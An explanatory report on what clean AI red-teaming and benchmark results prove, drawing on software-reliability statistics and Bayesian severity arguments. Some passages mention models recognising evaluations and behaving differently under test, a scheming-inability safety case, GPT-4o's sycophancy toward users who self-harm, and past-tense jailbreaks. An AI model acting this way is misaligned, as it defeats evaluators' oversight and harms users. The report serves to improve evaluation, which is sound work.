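# When a long clean test record means the tests are too easy

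## What a clean test record can mean

Red-teaming and capability evaluation are two common ways to look for dangers in an AI system before its public release. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately search for inputs and situations that make a system fail, such as a phrasing that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. A capability evaluation measures whether a model can do a given task, which in safety work is usually a dangerous one, such as breaking into a simulated company network. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University writes in *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, which draws on its December 2024 workshop, that red-teaming became a key method for generative AI early on. CSET adds that evaluation methods have not kept up with the systems.

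A failure is any event the tests are designed to detect, such as a harmful output, a crash, a broken defence or a completed dangerous task. A test record is clean when a run of tests finds no failures. The system may be safe, or the tests may have been unable to reveal a failure, in which case an unsafe system would have produced the same record.

Developers need to tell these apart because they use test results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs. In May 2026, more than 100 people from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. In the resulting 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, they judged current tests "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". They also noted that the worst behaviour an assessment finds is only a lower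 bound on the worst the system could do, so assessments tend to make systems look safer than they are. One of their examples is from April 2025, when OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how sycophantic GPT-4o had become, and the model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

### The parts of a test

A test needs some way to decide whether a result counts as a failure, which testers call the oracle. For ordinary software, the oracle can be as simple as a program that detects crashes, while for a chatbot it is usually a human judge or a second model that grades the replies.

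Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. Two teams can give the same model the same task and get very different scores because only one let the model use a command line and try fifty times.

The detection rate is the chance that a test procedure reveals a failure when the fault (the underlying weakness or ability that would produce the failure) is present. It depends on the inputs, the elicitation and the oracle, and it varies from fault to fault. A red-teaming campaign might nearly always expose a model that gives in to crude requests, and nearly never expose one that gives in only after an hour of conversation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes a similar point about published harm rates, which depend on the elicitation, the scoring rule, the sampling and the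 assumed attacker as well as the model. Using a stricter judge can raise the rate even when the model hasn't changed.

### Five explanations of the same record

At least five explanations compete when a record is clean, and several can be true at once.

1. Failures are absent or very rare. This is the explanation everyone hopes for, though "absent" and "very rare" are far apart in practice. A fault that shows itself once in a million conversations will probably stay hidden through a thousand tests, then appear every day in a product with millions of users.
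2. The testers ran too few tests. The inputs were sensible and the oracle worked, but the failure did not happen to come up.
3. The tests were too weak, or came from the wrong situations. Perhaps the attacks had been public for a year and the developer had already trained the model to refuse them. Or the testers sent single messages in English to a system that will spend hours browsing the web in forty languages.
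4. The oracle missed failures. A grader that searches for the words "I can't help with that" will record a refusal even if the dangerous instructions follow in the next paragraph. A crash detector will pass a program that quietly returns wrong answers.
5. The system behaved differently because it was under test. Some recent models can recognise an evaluation and adjust to it. A duller version of the problem arises when the test environment lacks something the real one has, such as an internet connection.

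Kaur says any inference from tests to deployment requires three things: a sample large enough to separate signal from noise, inputs that represent real use, and robustness beyond the particular prompts tested. Without the third, a clean record may show only that the system has learned to pass those particular tests.

These explanations are worth keeping separate because they call for different remedies. More of the same testing helps if there were too few tests, but not if the oracle can't detect the failure. Running ten thousand more prompts through a grader with that flaw will produce ten thousand more clean results and make the record look better.

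### What "too easy" means

In this report, a test is too easy when the system can easily look safe on it. In red-teaming, this happens when the attacks are weak. The term can be confusing for dangerous-capability tests, where the clean result is a low score and a model looks safe by failing the task. These tests are too easy when elicitation is weak. If the model refuses to attempt the task, or lacks a tool that a real attacker would give it, the low score reflects the set-up more than the model's ability. Some evaluators deal with refusals by testing "helpful-only" versions, which the developer has not trained to refuse.

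A task that is too hard can also make it too easy for a model to look safe. Suppose an attack takes twenty steps and only complete attacks count as successes. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time, independently of the others, will finish in fewer than one run in a thousand. At 90% per step, it will finish in about one run in eight. An evaluator who tries each model a few dozen times would probably see no successes from the weaker one, and could not tell whether it was far from succeeding or one modest improvement away.

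Google DeepMind used results of this kind in its published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The evidence came largely from the model's performance on tests of stealth and of awareness of its own situation. Six outside reviewers examined the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised its clarity but found no argument in it that behavioural tests alone were enough to support the conclusion. They cared less about whether the model had failed particular tasks than about how strongly those failures supported a claim of inability.

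### Dijkstra's remark

Computer scientists have long worried about this. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the best-known statement of the problem in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1969), where he wrote that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". People often quote the line as a quip, but he supported it with an argument about a piece of hardware.

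Dijkstra's university had installed a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2 to the power 54 possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but it had to be right for all of them because nobody knew in advance which ones its users would ask for. A feasible test would also cover only a tiny fraction and could miss whole classes of critical cases. In *Structured programming*, a working paper from the same month, Dijkstra argues that programs likewise have too many possible inputs for sampling to demonstrate that they are correct.

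Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that if a function has a finite set of inputs, testing all of them does prove it correct. A date function that has to work within 10,000 years of today has only about seven million possible inputs, which a computer can test quickly. Language models can't be tested this way, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces allows 10 to the power 50 prompts just ten pieces long, and a model that picks its words partly at random may answer the same prompt differently next time.

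Dijkstra made the other qualification himself. The conclusion holds when testers treat a mechanism as a black box, and his solution was to build programs whose structure allows a proof that they are correct. Evaluators of large AI models have no such proof, so they have to work out how much a finite number of clean results is worth. Dijkstra's "never" doesn't help with that, because it applies equally to one careless afternoon of testing and to a year of expert attack.

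### Mayo's severity principle

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed had it been false. She calls such a test severe.

The principle has a weak and a strong form. Under the weak form, if a method was practically guaranteed to agree with a claim, and had little or no capability of finding flaws in it, then its agreement is "bad evidence, no test". The strong form adds that if a test was highly capable of finding flaws in a claim and finds few or none, the result is evidence for the claim. Dijkstra's remark excludes this addition, but AI evaluators need it, because a clean record would be worthless without it.

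Mayo also distinguishes how probable a claim is from how well someone has tested it. A developer may have good reasons, from the way it built a model, to think the model is safe, even if the tests are worthless.

### One clean result, two detection rates

An example with 200 models shows how much the quality of the test matters. In this example, 100 of the models have a certain dangerous fault. One testing campaign detects the fault in 90% of the models that have it, another detects it in only 5%, and neither raises false alarms.

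Under the stronger campaign, 10 of the faulty models and all 100 sound models pass, so a model with a clean record has a 10 in 110, or 9%, chance of having the fault. Under the weaker campaign, 95 faulty models and all 100 sound ones pass, so the chance is 95 in 195, or 49%. Both campaigns produce the same report, "no failures found", but the chance was 50% before any testing, so the report from the weaker campaign gives the developer almost no information.

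By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a model has the fault after a clean result equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean result if the fault is present divided by its probability if the fault is absent. Kaur writes this ratio as (1 − q1)/(1 − q0), where q1 is the chance that the procedure registers a failure when the fault is present and q0 is the chance that it does so when the fault is absent. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged. The ratio is 0.10 for the stronger campaign and 0.95 for the weaker one.

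The q0 in the formula is easy to forget. Suppose a third campaign also has a detection rate of 90%, but its oracle wrongly reports a failure in 85% of sound models.

| Campaign | Faulty models that pass (of 100) | Sound models that pass (of 100) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a model with a clean record is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, no false alarms | 10 | 100 | 0.10 | 9% |
| 5% detection, no false alarms | 95 | 100 | 0.95 | 49% |
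| 90% detection, 85% false alarms | 10 | 15 | 0.67 | 40% |

Anyone who knew only how often the third campaign breaks faulty models would think it a formidable test. Kaur uses the same pair of rates to argue that a test should be judged by the gap between its results on unsafe systems and its results on safe ones, rather than by the attack's success rate.

The chance that a model is sound after passing also depends on how common the fault is. If only 2 models in 100 have the fault, a model that passes the weaker campaign is 98.1% likely to be sound, but it was already 98% likely to be sound before any testing.

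In this example the Bayesian analysis and Mayo's account agree, because the stronger campaign's 90% detection rate also makes it a severe test of the claim that the fault is absent. But Mayo (2025) argues in *Severe Testing* that the two can differ, since a likelihood ratio alone can strongly support a claim that nobody has properly tested. One of Mayo's two reasons is selection. If a company runs ten test suites and publishes only the clean one, the likelihood ratio for that suite is the same as if it had been the only one run, even though running ten made a clean report far more likely. Many Bayesians reply that once the data are in, only the likelihoods matter. AI evaluators need not settle this old dispute, because a Bayesian who knows about the nine unpublished suites can count them as data.

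Mayo's other reason, which is harder to answer, is that a likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, and both may be false. Five hundred clean prompts almost rule out a model that fails one time in ten, but they are almost no evidence against a model that fails once in a hundred thousand. A report that compares "safe" only with "fails one time in ten" will therefore make the evidence look overwhelming. The 90% in the example has the same limitation, because it is a rate for one particular fault.

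The example also supplied its detection rates, but real testers seldom know theirs. They can't work them out from a clean record, because a sound model would have passed both the strong campaign and the weak one. Mayo illustrates where such a rate can come from. Before a trip to Britain, she weighs herself on three scales and checks that each registers an extra three pounds when she picks up three copies of a one-pound book. On her return, all three scales show a gain of four or five pounds and the books still weigh what they should, so she concludes that she has gained weight. Had the scales shown no change, the check with the books would have given her reason to believe that she hadn't gained three pounds or more, but not that she hadn't gained an ounce.

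## What zero failures prove when tests are independent

A clean record can rule out high failure rates but not very low ones. When the tests are independent, a short calculation shows which rates it can rule out. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use. Testers draw n of those inputs at random, and their oracle catches every failure. Each test then passes with probability 1 − p. Because the tests are independent, these probabilities multiply, so all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails on one input in a hundred will pass 100 such tests 37% of the time, and 300 tests 5% of the time.

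### The rule of three

The same formula shows which failure rates would make a clean record surprising. Statisticians often use a probability of 5% as the threshold. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests, and the approximation is called the rule of three.

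James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out the rule for doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* By 1995 keyhole surgery was booming, and surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths. That year Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded them of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, giving it for series of more than 30 cases. By this rule, a surgeon who has lost none of 50 patients has ruled out only death rates above about 6%.

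The bound means that a system with a failure rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests. People can easily misread it as an estimate of the failure rate, which may be zero, or as a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n.

Testers can also use the formula to decide how many tests to run. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies it to software that estimates customers' ages so that shops don't sell restricted goods to children. For 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than 5% of under-age customers, it has to catch every one of about 60 in the test. For a limit of 0.5% the number is about 600, and for 0.2% it is about 1,500.

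Adding several of these bounds exaggerates the total risk, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes as compounded pessimism. Suppose a developer runs 520 clean tests in each of ten harm categories. The bound for each category is 0.57%, so the sum is 5.7%. But if the ten rates added up to 5.7%, the chance of ten clean records would be less than one in a trillion.

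### The Bayesian count

A regulator would usually rather know how probable it is that the system is good enough. Calculating this requires a prior, a statement of how plausible each failure rate was before the tests. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the probability that the rate is below x after n clean tests is 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹. Under this prior, a tester needs 4,602 clean tests to be 99% sure that a system fails less than once in a thousand demands.

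*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) cites this figure and lists its assumptions, including the uniform prior and an oracle that never errs. The classical calculation, which uses no prior, requires 4,603 clean tests, one more than the calculation with a uniform prior.

The uniform prior is less neutral than it sounds, because it gives even odds that the system fails more than half the time. Another common "noninformative" choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, and with it about 3,300 clean tests would be enough. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when nobody has seen a failure. It argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative", and so recommends putting what one knows into the prior.

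### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

One failure in a thousand is far too many for some systems. Critical equipment in civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

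*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system that has one chance in a billion of failing on a ten-hour flight. The mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait 1,141,550 years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. By the rule of three, testers would have to run the system three times as long without a failure to establish this reliability with 95% confidence.

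Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. They assume that failures arrive at random at a constant rate, about which the observer knows nothing beforehand. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is then t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a thousand hours without a failure give an even chance of surviving another thousand. An even chance of surviving another billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free observation.

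A more confident prior avoids this problem, but then the confidence comes from the prior. In one of their examples, testers who have seen 1,000 hours without a failure conclude that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, they must have put the chance at about 46% before testing began.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem either, because the faults that cause failures most often are found first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with test data from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times.

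Engineers can also estimate a very low failure rate by multiplying small probabilities, but only if the failures are independent. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority, so that it fails only when at least two versions go wrong together. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, the system fails about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can test whether the versions do fail independently. They might fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as independence would predict, and a hundred years of testing would still probably be clean. Where researchers have been able to check, the assumption of independence has found little support. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would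 predict.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, they can finish the necessary testing in 1.32 years. A flight-control computer handles at least ten inputs a second, so testing at that rate would be no faster than real use. Testers of a popular chatbot lack this advantage too, since it may receive more prompts in a day than any benchmark contains.

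Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit on the reliability that testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they denied having set one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can afford. Cheap simulation had made much longer tests possible by then, but some of the doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and the oracle, which judges whether each output is correct, were reliable.

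### How much a clean benchmark is worth

In July 2026 Kaur applied this kind of arithmetic to AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, contains 520 harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful answer to one such request in a thousand has a 59% chance of passing all 520. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability, and the middle columns of the table show how it changes with benchmark size.

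| Harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds of this rate against half this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 138 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1,386 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% | 13,862 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 138,629 |

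The largest of the eight public test suites in Kaur's comparison has 2,100 prompts. It would usually expose a harm that occurs once in a thousand answers and usually miss one that occurs once in ten thousand.

For the last column, Kaur compares a model with the given harm rate to one with half that rate, because 50% is the reduction safety reports most often claim. With 520 clean prompts and a rate of one in a thousand, the likelihood ratio is (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77. A developer who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance.

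A harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many prompts to test for, so if a benchmark's size is limited, a clean result can't provide the required evidence about harms below a certain rate. Kaur sets the limit at 100,000 independent prompts. If a clean result has to at least halve the odds, the lowest rate that many prompts can test for is about one harmful answer in 72,000. A developer who thinks a wrong release is much worse than a delay would demand stronger evidence, which 100,000 prompts can provide only for more common harms. For harms too rare to test within the limit, Kaur recommends that evaluators stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

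The boundary depends on which harm rates are compared. Telling a harm rate from half that rate is harder than telling it from zero, so the boundary would fall to about one in 144,000 if the alternative were a model that never fails. Kaur does not claim that a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, lies below the boundary, since nobody has good measurements of how often models provide such help.

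Kaur assumed the same harm rates for every suite, taking them from published estimates, so a suite's score in the comparison depends only on how many prompts it has. Two of the eight suites don't measure harmful answers. XSTest checks whether a model refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. Kaur expects the broad finding that current benchmarks are adequate for harms of one in a hundred and inadequate for one in ten thousand to hold, but doesn't expect the exact percentages to. The paper acknowledges that the mathematics goes back to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

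### When a clean record is stronger than a failure

Safety benchmarks work well where harm would be common, and Kaur also rejects the view that they are close to worthless. A model that gave harmful answers 1% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without one, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts. After 458 prompts with no harmful answers, the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate fall tenfold. AdvBench has more than 458 prompts, so a developer with a clean AdvBench result could make a stronger claim about such a harm than developers usually do.

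Comparing two models takes far more data. Evaluators would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1%. With AdvBench, they would detect it only 23% of the time.

Kaur then asks whether a clean record is stronger or weaker evidence than a record with exactly one failure. Evidence is measured in bits, and one bit doubles or halves the odds. For 520 prompts, and again comparing a harm rate with half that rate, the two records are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about one in 750. When the higher rate is one in 500, Kaur's formulas give a clean record 0.75 bits in favour of the lower rate and a single failure 0.25 bits in favour of the higher rate. A developer who expects harm to be about that common should therefore adjust their odds more after a clean record than after one failure.

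The order reverses for rarer harms. At a rate of one in 10,000, a single failure provides 0.96 bits of information and a clean record only 0.04, because nearly every model would have passed anyway.

The comparison is less striking at higher rates. Kaur reports that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean record carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. But a model with that rate would produce about five failures in 520 prompts, and a model with half the rate would produce two or three, so seeing only one is also evidence for the lower rate. On a benchmark of this size, a single failure is evidence for the higher rate only if that rate is below about one in 375. A clean record therefore outweighs a failure that points the other way only in a narrow range of rates, from about one in 750 to one in 375. Larger benchmarks shift this range towards rarer harms.

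So far this section has covered how often a model fails, but sometimes the developer needs to know whether the model can produce a certain output at all, such as working instructions for a weapon. One reproduced failure is then nearly conclusive. If the procedure would wrongly report such an output from an incapable model 5% of the time, a reproduced finding can multiply the odds that the model can produce it by up to 20. A clean benchmark hardly changes those odds if the output is rare.

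### Why a whole campaign counts as one trial

A skilled attacker can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Kaur compares the two by their discrimination per clean trial, measured in bits. This is the absolute value of the base-2 logarithm of a clean result's likelihood ratio, (1 − q1)/(1 − q0), where q1 and q0 are again a procedure's chances of registering a failure in an unsafe and a safe model.

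In the example with 200 models, the campaign that detected 90% of faulty models, with no false alarms, yields 3.3 bits when it finds nothing. The campaign that detected 5% yields 0.07 bits, so testers would need about 45 independent runs of it, all clean, to match one clean run of the other.

In Kaur's illustration, one clean run of a campaign with q1 at 90% and q0 at 10% provides 3.17 bits. A benchmark testing for a one-in-a-thousand harm would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much. If q0 is 85%, five clean runs provide only 2.92 bits, and if q0 is also 90%, a clean run provides none. Kaur chose these rates to show how the formula behaves, and they don't describe any real campaign. In practice, evaluators have to estimate q1 on a model known to have the fault. Estimating q0 is even harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable.

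These bits are for the whole campaign. An expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run one trial. The messages are not independent, because a wrong idea about the model's weak point at the tenth message can spoil the ninety that follow. Counting them as a hundred trials would turn 3.17 bits into an absurd 317. Kaur thinks this is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the formula in their own favour. A second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. Even then, five teams who have learned from the same published attacks will tend to miss the same faults.

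Kaur thinks the most important open question about the result is whether adaptive attackers can get past the boundary for rare harms. The calculation assumes a fixed limit on the number of independent trials, and a procedure whose required effort grew more slowly as harms became rarer would move the boundary.

### Related prompts and effective sample size

Benchmark prompts aren't fully independent, because they usually come from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. A model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to get the effective sample size, where m is the average number of prompts in a family of related prompts and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family.

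With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent prompts, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of roughly 2% instead of 0.57%. If the correlation were perfect, 520 prompts in families of 26 would count as 20. Kaur cautions that the correction is approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, which represents differences between families directly. Under either method, correlation makes an all-clean result more likely at any given harm rate, so the result is less informative.

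Published results often leave out what readers need for the correction. In 2023, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had led Claude 2 to give a response worse than a fixed refusal. This implies a rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't publish how many of them were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses.

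In the extreme case, a model recognises the test and adopts a single policy for all of it. Ten thousand prompts, however varied, then show the result of only one choice.

### When test inputs differ from real ones

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users write in a language that the testers never used, and the model gives harmful answers to half of their requests. Its overall failure rate is one in 200. A million clean tests in other languages would put the upper bound on the failure rate at three in a million, but that bound would apply only to those languages, not to the whole product. More clean tests in the same languages would only move the bound further below the product's true failure rate.

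Kaur argues that all the harm may come from inputs that the tests almost never sample and that users send constantly. A clean result therefore places no limit on failures in use unless something links the test inputs to what users send. To check how similar they are, Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar set of 400 prompts, with 9,089 queries real users had sent to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This comparison covers only ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be much closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check against.

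Software engineers ran into the same difficulty much earlier. Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knows how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. Realistic testing is sometimes possible, and they cite industrial projects where predictions from such tests held up in later use. Still, Littlewood and Wright's own model assumes that test inputs match real use perfectly, which they call an "unrealistic assumption." In the age-estimation study, Ivrissimtzis and colleagues left out very young children, whom the software would almost certainly have classified correctly. Including them would have lengthened the clean record without showing how well the software classifies seventeen-year-olds.

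Red-teamers deliberately choose inputs they expect to be harder than those in ordinary use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that passing a harder test doesn't guarantee that software will pass an easier one. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five, but software lacks this continuity because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress. Language models have the same weakness. Some of the published attacks that Kaur cites get past a model's refusals by putting the request in the past tense.

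## How further clean results can lower confidence

If the tests might be unable to detect failures at all, a long clean record is partly evidence that they can't detect them, and confidence in the system can fall as clean results accumulate. The rule of three assumes an oracle that catches every failure, which is why, under that rule, every additional clean test tightens the bound on the failure rate and more testing can only help.

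### An example with blind tests

Suppose a system is safe enough if it fails no more than once in 10,000 uses. Before testing, an assessor is 99% sure that the tests work and that the system fails at exactly that rate. The assessor gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that the system is unsafe and the tests are blind, meaning they would come out clean whatever the system did.

The acceptable system has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, while blind tests are certain to produce a clean record. By Bayes' theorem, the two explanations then have weights of 0.99 × 0.37 and 0.01 × 1, or about 0.364 and 0.010, so confidence in safety falls from 99% to 97%. After 50,000 clean tests it falls to 40%, because even the acceptable system should have failed about five times by then and had only a 0.7% chance of never failing.

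| Clean tests in a row | Chance that the acceptable system passes them all | Confidence in safety | Confidence if the system may be fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 97.3% | 98.5% |
| 50,000 | 0.7% | 40.0% | 98.0% |
| 100,000 | under 0.01% | 0.4% | 98.0% |

In the last column, the assessor gives half of the 99% to a third possibility, that the tests work and the system has no faults. A fault-free system passes every test, so it explains a clean record as well as blind tests do. The odds stay at 49.5 to 1 in favor of a fault-free system over blind tests however long testing continues, and confidence in safety settles at 98%. By 50,000 tests, nearly all of that confidence depends on the system being fault-free, which the assessor initially thought no more likely than not.

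The example leaves out the possibility that the tests would expose an unsafe system, which is the usual reason for testing. Suppose the assessor assigns a probability of 80% to the acceptable system, 19% to a system that fails once in 100 uses and that the tests would expose, and 1% to an unsafe system with blind tests. Clean results raise confidence at first because they quickly rule out the system that fails once in 100 uses. Confidence rises from 80% to a peak of nearly 99% after about 750 tests, then falls to 97% after 10,000 tests and 35% after 50,000.

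### A faulty oracle

In 2007, Littlewood and Wright found a reversal of this kind in a fuller model of how an assessor judges safety software. The model is a Bayesian belief network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities influence which others, with probabilities attached to each. The assessor wants to know whether a system fails less than once in a thousand demands. The evidence is a run of tests and a formal verification that the system matches its specification, the document that sets out what it should do.

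Both the specification and the oracle may be wrong. A wrong specification makes an unreliable system more likely. It probably makes a wrong oracle more likely too, since doubts about what the system should do also make it harder to judge whether the system has done it. For simplicity, Littlewood and Wright assume in their model that a correct oracle catches every failure and an incorrect one catches none. They chose the second assumption to be pessimistic.

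They then searched numerically for cases in which good news lowered confidence. In one case, which uses only the test results, the assessor starts out 99.4% sure that the specification and the oracle are both correct. If the specification is correct, the system probably fails about once in 2,500 demands, well within the limit. The assessor also allows a 0.4% chance that both are wrong. With a wrong specification, the system would fail about a third of the time.

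Confidence that the system meets the limit starts at 0.996 and falls to 0.668 after 17,921 tests without a failure. A system that fails once in 2,500 demands should have failed about seven times by then, so the assessor starts to suspect the oracle, and the probability that it is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%.

A wrong oracle is harmless if the system is sound. About 13 points of that 47% belong to cases where the specification is correct and the system is probably fine. The other 33 points, where the specification is wrong too, are what lower confidence in the system. Doubt about the oracle has this effect only because the assessor believes that bad oracles and bad systems tend to occur together.

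A variant of the earlier example shows how much this association matters. Suppose a system is 99% likely to be safe and, independently, the tests are 1% likely to be blind. A safe system fails once in 10,000 uses and an unsafe one once in 100. Confidence that the system is safe rises to 99.97% after 10,000 clean tests and falls to 99.4% after 50,000, but it never drops below its initial 99%.

Littlewood and Wright found that a successful verification could lower confidence in the same way. In another of their cases, 10,006 clean tests raised confidence from 0.800 to 0.9996. Adding a successful verification lowered it to 0.967, even though the verification would have raised confidence if it had been the only evidence.

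The researchers had not expected these results when they built the model, and said that the examples show "what might happen, rather than what will happen" when real experts assess real systems. Some of the beliefs that produce the effect look odd, such as near-certainty that a specification is correct. When the assessor held less extreme beliefs, 80% sure of the specification and 80% sure of the oracle, clean tests mostly raised confidence, which fell only very slightly at the end.

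### Which assumptions produce the fall

Littlewood and Wright left open whether the effect was peculiar to their model. To find out, Tyrväinen (2014) analyzed the formula in *Counterintuitive results from Bayesian belief network software reliability model*, as part of Finnish research on software in nuclear power plants.

Two terms account for nearly all of the fall from 0.996 to 0.668. The first is the probability that the specification and oracle are both wrong and a bad system passes every test. It stays at 0.0041 regardless of the number of tests, because a wrong oracle never records a failure. The second is the probability that the specification and oracle are both correct and an imperfect system passes every test. It drops from 0.9900 to 0.0024 over the 17,921 tests, so it starts more than 200 times as large as the first term and ends smaller.

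Tyrväinen thought it unrealistic in most cases to assume that a wrong oracle misses every failure, and tried a milder assumption. Under this assumption, there is some probability that the wrong oracle misses every failure. Otherwise, it catches failures only as well as a correct oracle would with half as many tests.

| Chance that a wrong oracle is completely blind | Confidence after 17,921 clean tests |
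|---|---|
| 100% | 0.668 |
| 90% | 0.687 |
| 70% | 0.730 |
| 50% | 0.785 |
| 30% | 0.853 |
| 10% | 0.943 |
| 0% | 1.00 |

The effect shrinks slowly as a wrong oracle becomes less likely to be blind. Even at a 10% chance of blindness, confidence ends below its starting value of 0.996. How well a wrong oracle works when it isn't blind matters much less. If it does only as well as a correct oracle with a tenth of the tests, confidence in the 50% row changes from 0.785 to 0.793. The change is small because the bad system in the example fails about a third of the time, so over thousands of tests even a poor oracle would detect some of those failures.

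The assessor's initial beliefs also matter. When Tyrväinen assigned a probability of about 10% to only the oracle being wrong and another 10% to only the specification being wrong, clean tests raised confidence from 0.896 to 0.963, because a correct oracle would have exposed most of the systems built to a wrong specification. Confidence also fell less when the good system was more reliable. If it fails about once in 8,000 demands instead of once in 2,500, a clean record is less surprising and confidence falls only to 0.976.

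Tyrväinen concluded that the reversal is theoretically possible in other models too. It requires only that the tests are less able to expose failures when the oracle is wrong, and that the assessor's initial beliefs give the most weight to the right terms. It is not known whether real assessors hold such beliefs.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

All of these calculations require a complete prior, which hardly anyone can give with confidence. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the method calculates the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the tests.

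For example, an assessor might be 75% sure that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands, and want to show that it fails no more than once in 10,000. The worst prior puts the whole 75% on a rate of exactly one in 100,000, the highest rate that belief allows. It puts the other 25% just above one in 10,000, because a system that only just misses the requirement is the hardest to tell from one that meets it. If the tests are independent, the worst-case confidence is 88% after 10,000 clean tests and reaches 99% after about 39,000.

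*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to assessors who state beliefs about any number of failure-rate ranges. Salako and Muhammad show that when tests are independent, more clean results always raise the worst-case probability that the software will handle a given number of future demands without failing.

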